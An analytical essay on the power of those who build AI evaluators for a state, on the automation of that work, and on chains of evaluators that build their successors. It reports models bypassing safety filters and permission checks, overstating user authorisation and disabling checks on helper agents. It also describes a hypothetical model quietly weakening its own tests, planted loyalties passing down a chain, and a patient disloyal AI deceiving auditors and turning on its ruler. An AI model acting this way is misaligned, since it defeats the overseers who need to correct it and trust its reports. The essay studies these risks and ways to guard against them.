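If a ministry loses $2 million a day without its evaluator and needs 180 days and $20 million to build another, the evaluator's builders could hold out for $380 million. If a rival's evaluator already runs alongside the first and could take over in 5 days, the figure falls to $30 million. If the ministry has no rival evaluator but owns a working copy of the first that the builders can't switch off, it might lose just $100,000 a day as the copy goes out of date, and the builders could demand $38 million. In this example, holding a copy protects the ministry almost as well as having a rival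 ready, and is probably cheaper.

Good documentation shortens $T$. For an evaluator, it includes the training data, every version of the rubric, the reasons for each exclusion and the results of old tests, in enough detail for strangers to take over. Fuchs's papers gave the Soviet Union this kind of documentation from a team on the other side of the world. Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union would still have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them, so they saved two or three years at most. It still had to find uranium and build reactors, just as a new team of evaluator builders would need computing power and experienced people as well as files.

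Builders have little reason to write documentation that makes them dispensable, so the ruler has to test it, and could use a method from banking. The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation has long advised banks to make employees in sensitive posts take two consecutive weeks of leave, because many frauds need the culprit's constant attention and come to light when someone else does the job. If a ruler sent the main builders away for two weeks every year, their deputies would have to retrain and update the evaluator from the written instructions. This would show whether the instructions were complete, and might also expose a corrupt builder who had been making small corrections by hand.

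Rival teams reduce $T$ further, but only if they are ready before the dispute starts. The Pentagon had contracts with other AI companies before its quarrel with Anthropic. In 1948 the Soviet project also asked a second team, led by the physicist Igor Tamm, to check another group's calculations for a hydrogen bomb. Within months Andrei Sakharov, a junior member of Tamm's team, had proposed a different design, which the project eventually built. People who are good enough to check a builder's work may be good enough to replace the builder. This is useful to a ruler, who still needs such people just as much.

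Deadlines can make these preparations useless. If a ruler needs a reliable evaluator for an election in 30 days, a replacement that takes 180 days comes too late, and the builders can demand as much as winning the election is worth to the ruler. The OpenAI board was in this situation in 2023, when it could have lost nearly all its staff by delaying a few days. A builder with a grievance has reason to wait for such a moment. The ruler can avoid some of these moments by freezing a tested version of the evaluator well before any important date, so that nobody needs to change it.

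Force weakens the builders' bargaining position without making their skill less scarce. A ruler who can imprison builders may be able to pay them less, and one who closes the border can stop them from taking an offer elsewhere, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do. But both measures deter the foreign engineers and ambitious students the ruler would need for the next team. They also discourage honest builders from reporting mistakes. If an engineer discovers that last month's update made the evaluator wrongly pass 20,000 items, and expects the police to call it sabotage, it is safest to correct the evaluator in secret, and the ruler ends up with a team that hides its changes even though none of its members is disloyal.

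## Can AI systems build the evaluators, and who holds the power then?

If engineers hide their changes, bargain over pay or leave for a rival, a ruler may hope to replace them with AI as well. According to a fourth view of who ends up with the power, AI systems will take over building evaluators and the engineers will lose their hold on the ruler, but the ruler will then depend on AI systems that neither the ruler nor the ruler's staff can judge. This view starts from a claim about the pace of automation, on which there is a fair amount of evidence.

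### How much of the builders' work AI already does

Anthropic has tried AI on a problem that every builder of evaluators faces, which is how a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. Researchers measure success by how much of a performance gap the training closes. Say the supervisor answers 60% of questions correctly, and the stronger model would reach 90% if it learned from perfect answers. If it learns from the supervisor's flawed answers and reaches 75%, it has recovered half of the gap:

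$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{75 - 60}{90 - 60} = 50\%$$

Two human researchers spent a week on the problem and recovered 23%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents working in parallel recovered 97%, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, which seems to describe the same experiment. The agents cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of research.

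The task suited AI because every attempt got a score. No such score exists for deciding whether a permit evaluator should take hairline cracks into account. But Claude is also improving at choices that are harder to score. Anthropic tested whether it could pick a better next step than a human researcher had chosen at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web reports that it did so 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by the following April.

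AI also makes it easier to take over somebody else's work. In the CORE-Bench benchmark, a model receives a published paper's code and data and has to reproduce the findings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. A model that can do this could probably help rebuild an evaluator from good documentation. In the earlier example, builders could hold out for $380 million because a replacement would take 180 days. If AI cuts the replacement time to 30 days, that figure falls to $80 million. Builders may therefore lose much of their bargaining power long before AI can do their whole job.

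The broadest measure is in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is also an evaluator's judgment, and someone had to decide how large Claude's part must be to count as leading. A different definition might have given 15% or 40%, but it would be hard to find one that showed no increase.

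Outsiders have had trouble checking such claims. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion on automated research, partly because it had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before fully automating it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, was more favourable. METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

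Anthropic gave METR a lot of private data for a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it noted that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. So a ruler who asks how far AI has replaced the builders will get most of the answer from the builders' employer. However, Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk staff's.

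People are still better at much of the work. Anthropic judged in September that Mythos 5.1 was well below its human researchers and engineers. *Our latest work*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, lists a November test in which Epoch gave six models, including the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, real tasks from its own staff. None met its standard for an employee.

### A model that helped to repair its own tests

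Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had used the model extensively to debug the software testing it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company warned that a misaligned model could influence the infrastructure meant to measure it. It also warned that as models improve and schedules stay tight, staff may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

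The influence could be hard to spot. If 10 of 200 test tasks keep crashing, for example, the model might add a time limit. This stops the crashes but also cuts off the slowest and hardest tasks, so the model looks less capable than it is. An engineer with a deadline would probably approve the change, and might be right to, since an honest programmer could have written it.

Anthropic gave two reasons for thinking the risk was small. It believed its standard training was unlikely to produce dangerous and coherent goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, at least to the extent that Opus 4.6 had helped repair the tests that looked for those goals. But Anthropic also had reports from staff who used the model and results from outside testers.

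The first reason is a little weaker for later models. By September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Neither reason is much evidence about whether somebody at the company had deliberately planted a loyalty.

Later models have taken on more of the assessment. Opus 4.6 later audited Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5 audited Mythos 5.1 and reviewed the draft chapter on its alignment. People still wrote the final account and decided whether to release each model, but each of these assessments relied on a model that an earlier assessment had cleared.

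AI systems that build evaluators would also need the controls used on human builders, such as second signatures, and they may bypass those controls without any disloyal motive. Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it launched helper agents with the permission checks turned off. In all these cases, it was trying to finish the user's task. These made up fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored, but at that rate an AI workforce producing a million responses a day could have nearly 100 such cases a day.

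A ruler could have a rival company's model debug the tests instead. This would help against a model that protects itself, but the rival's model might change the tests to make its competitor look bad.

### A chain of five evaluators

Suppose a ministry replaces its permit evaluator every year, and each evaluator helps build the next. The evaluators are general language models, so they can write code and training cases as well as judge permits. The table shows one way the work of building evaluators might pass to them over five generations.

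| Evaluator | Who builds it | Starting model | Standard | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Twelve engineers | Engineers choose it | Engineers write the rubric | Engineers write and mark 2,000 cases |
| 2 | Eight engineers, with Evaluator 1 labelling training cases | Engineers choose it | Engineers revise the rubric | Engineers write new cases and Evaluator 1 marks them |
| 3 | Four engineers, with Evaluator 2 writing and labelling training cases | Engineers choose it | Evaluator 2 drafts changes and engineers edit them | Evaluator 2 writes and marks new cases, and engineers read a sample |
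| 4 | One engineer, who supervises Evaluator 3 | The engineer picks from a shortlist by Evaluator 3 | The engineer approves a draft by Evaluator 3 | The engineer reads Evaluator 3's summary |
| 5 | Evaluator 4 | An official approves a recommendation | An official approves a summary | An official sees the word "passed" |

A human makes or approves every choice in the last three columns, even in the bottom row, so a human is still formally in charge. But the only source of information for the official responsible for Evaluator 5 is Evaluator 4. If Evaluator 4 recommends a poor starting model, the official has no way to know that a better one was available.

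Small changes can add up along such a chain. Suppose the ministry accepts a new evaluator if it agrees with the old one on at least 97% of items. If each new evaluator changes the verdict on 2%, they all pass. If those changes all favour leniency and never affect the same item twice, Evaluator 5 disagrees with Evaluator 1 on 8% of items, or 80,000 a day, although nobody approved a change of that size.

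The ministry can remedy this with little effort by locking away the 2,000 cases that the engineers marked by hand, keeping them out of all training, and running every new evaluator on them. Evaluator 5 would disagree with the engineers' marks on about 160 more cases than Evaluator 1 did, a difference that is hard to miss. An official could count the disagreements, provided that a machine outside the chain runs the test.

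This remedy also keeps the twelve engineers influential after they have left. Their marks, including any they made in a hurry, become the standard for every later evaluator. Their other choices can last too. If they wrote in the rubric that Evaluator 1 should ignore hairline cracks, the training cases it labelled for Evaluator 2 treat cracked buildings as acceptable. Even if the ministry later deletes that line, Evaluator 2 has already learned from those cases to accept the cracks, and it writes the cases for Evaluator 3.

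A planted loyalty might also survive. If it has a chance $s$ of surviving each of the four handovers,

$$P(\text{Evaluator 5 has the loyalty}) = s^4$$

The result is about 6% when $s$ is 50% and about 81% when $s$ is 95%. A narrow, unprotected loyalty is probably nearer the lower figure, especially if the ministry changes the starting model, since hidden traits mostly failed to pass between different base models in the experiments on number sequences. The higher figure would suit an evaluator that understood its loyalty and worked to pass it on. The fictional Agent-4 does this, and AI Futures Project notes that in its case this means aligning its successor to itself. Researchers can't yet reliably produce such a broad loyalty on purpose.

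Honest mistakes may be the more likely problem. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that research by AI agents will contain systematic errors that nobody detects, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. One reason is that training pushes agents toward the mistakes reviewers are least likely to catch. For example, an AI builder might propose 1,000 changes to an evaluator, of which 80 are obviously wrong and 20 are subtly wrong. Reviewers reject the 80, and further training teaches the builder to avoid such mistakes. The reviewers then find nothing to reject in the next batch and may conclude that the builder has become perfect, even though it still makes the subtle mistakes.

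The paper also predicts that agents' errors will differ from human errors and resemble each other, because the agents share weights, data and training. This makes it easy to be overconfident when combining evidence. If five AI-written arguments for an evaluator's safety each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000. If one shared blind spot could undermine them all, that chance may be as high as 1 in 10.

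Later evaluators are more capable, so they might also repair earlier ones' mistakes. If each of the four successors has a 30% chance of finding an old fault, the chance that at least one finds it is 76%. Anthropic is unsure which tendency would be stronger if AI systems fully took over their own development. The company warns, in a passage The Decoder quotes, that occasional misalignment might build up, becoming more common and harder to understand until people could no longer control it.

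Automated auditors are easier to test than human ones. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that skilled human auditors are scarce and can't play the same auditing game twice, because they already know the answer. An AI auditor can start afresh a thousand times, so the ministry could measure how often it finds a planted fault. But this gives a success rate only for the kinds of fault that people thought to plant.

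### Harari's argument about dictators

If Evaluator 5 does go wrong, the harm depends on how many people it has to mislead. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that an algorithm could take control of a dictatorship more easily than a democracy. It may only have to manipulate one suspicious person, whereas in a democracy it would have to get past a legislature, courts, newspapers and regional governments.

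Harari's historical example is the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to the island of Capri and left Sejanus, the commander of his guard, in control of the information that reached him. Sejanus became the most powerful man in Rome without taking the throne. Harari then imagines a dictator in 2050 whose security algorithm reports that the defence minister is planning a coup and asks for permission to kill him. If the dictator trusts the algorithm, it can get rid of anyone who threatens it by accusing them, but if he doesn't and the report is true, he may be killed within hours.

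An algorithm with no ambitions of its own could still do a dictator a lot of damage by making mistakes. Suppose it assesses 500 senior officials every day, with a 0.1% chance of wrongly accusing each one. It would falsely report a plot about once every two days, or some 180 times a year, and a dictator who acted on every report would soon run out of loyal officials.

According to the ancient historian Josephus, Tiberius learned of the danger from a letter that his sister-in-law Antonia, whom Sejanus didn't control, sent to Capri, and he had Sejanus executed. A modern ruler could keep a few such independent sources of information, or buy evaluators from companies that don't cooperate with each other. But a ruler who has replaced the lieutenants with evaluators and the builders with AI has removed most of the people who might warn of such a danger.

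### A loyal evaluator and a patient one

A long record of good service might not show a ruler that an AI is loyal. In the notes to its OpenBrain story, AI Futures Project explains that events would look basically identical from the outside if the AI were exploiting the chief executive and planning to turn on him later. A disloyal AI would also give him good advice and defeat his rivals, because it gains from his success until it no longer needs him. The project suggests that this risk might deter people from trying a takeover with an AI's help, since they would need to be unreasonably confident in its loyalty.

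A calculation shows how little a good record may be worth. Suppose that at each of the five stages in the ministry's chain there is a 2% chance that disloyalty gets in and the tests miss it. The chance that Evaluator 5 is loyal is then $0.98^5$, or 90%, which makes the odds about 9 to 1. After the ruler has watched it for a while,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{clean record if loyal})}{P(\text{clean record if disloyal})}$$

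A patient, disloyal evaluator behaves perfectly until the day it acts against the ruler. A clean record is equally likely whether the evaluator is loyal or disloyal, so the fraction is 1, and after 1,000 good days the odds that it is loyal are still 9 to 1. A clumsier disloyal evaluator might have a 0.1% chance each day of a slip that the ruler notices. It would have only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 days without one, so a clean record raises the odds of loyalty to about 25 to 1, a probability of 96%.

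Surprise tests can speed this up, but only if the evaluator can't recognise them. In the AI Futures story, rival companies get permission to audit OpenBrain's best model with their own AI systems. The model knows when they are testing it and can deceive or hack their tools, so the audits find nothing wrong. Current models are much weaker, so a ruler will learn more by testing them now than by waiting.

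### Would well-aligned evaluators remove the problem?

An optimist could reply that this argument assumes developers will fail to make AI systems that reliably do what their principal wants. If they succeed, Evaluator 5 will be loyal, and so will every AI system that helped to build it. The ruler would then no longer depend on lieutenants or builders.

This is right about what would happen, but the ruler has to decide beforehand whether to dismiss the people who could step in if the evaluator failed. That decision depends on the evidence that the evaluator is loyal, which may be no better for a perfectly loyal evaluator than for a disloyal one.

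The optimist can fairly answer that rulers never have certainty. If human lieutenants have a 4% chance of overthrowing the ruler in a given year, an evaluator that is 97% likely to be loyal looks slightly safer, even if a disloyal one would certainly strike that year. The break-even point is 96% confidence in the evaluator's loyalty. On the figures above, nearly three years of clean service would raise the ruler's confidence to about that level if a disloyal evaluator would be clumsy. If it would be patient, the ruler's confidence would stay at 90%, and the ruler should keep the lieutenants.

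These percentages are invented, and a real ruler would have trouble replacing them with better ones. Rulers can estimate the danger from their lieutenants because history is full of coups and they know the lieutenants personally. Nobody has comparable experience with evaluators that run a state. Tools for looking inside the model might eventually supply better evidence, but they aren't reliable enough yet.

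Without such tools, the ruler could use Evaluator 4 to check whether Evaluator 5 is loyal, but that means relying on Evaluator 3, which cleared Evaluator 4, and so on back to Evaluator 1, which the twelve engineers cleared. Automating the later stages takes away the engineers' power to stop work, and eleven of them may have lost their jobs by the fourth generation. But the ruler's confidence in the whole chain still depends partly on whether the engineers were honest at the start.

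The ruler can reduce this dependence by having a new team with no ties to the first build an evaluator from a different starting model and mark a new set of cases by hand. The ruler could then compare the two chains of evaluators. But the new team must work without help from the existing evaluators, and after several years of automation, few people may still have the practice to do so.

As long as people make the important choices, power over the evaluators probably stays with the few who select the starting model, write the standard and keep the locked test. They may be fewer than the engineers they replaced, and selectorate theory implies that they can demand more if few others could do the job. If a ruler hands those choices to AI as well, no human builder can bargain by refusing to do the work. The ruler can then ask only the AI whether the evaluator still applies the standard the ruler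 approved.
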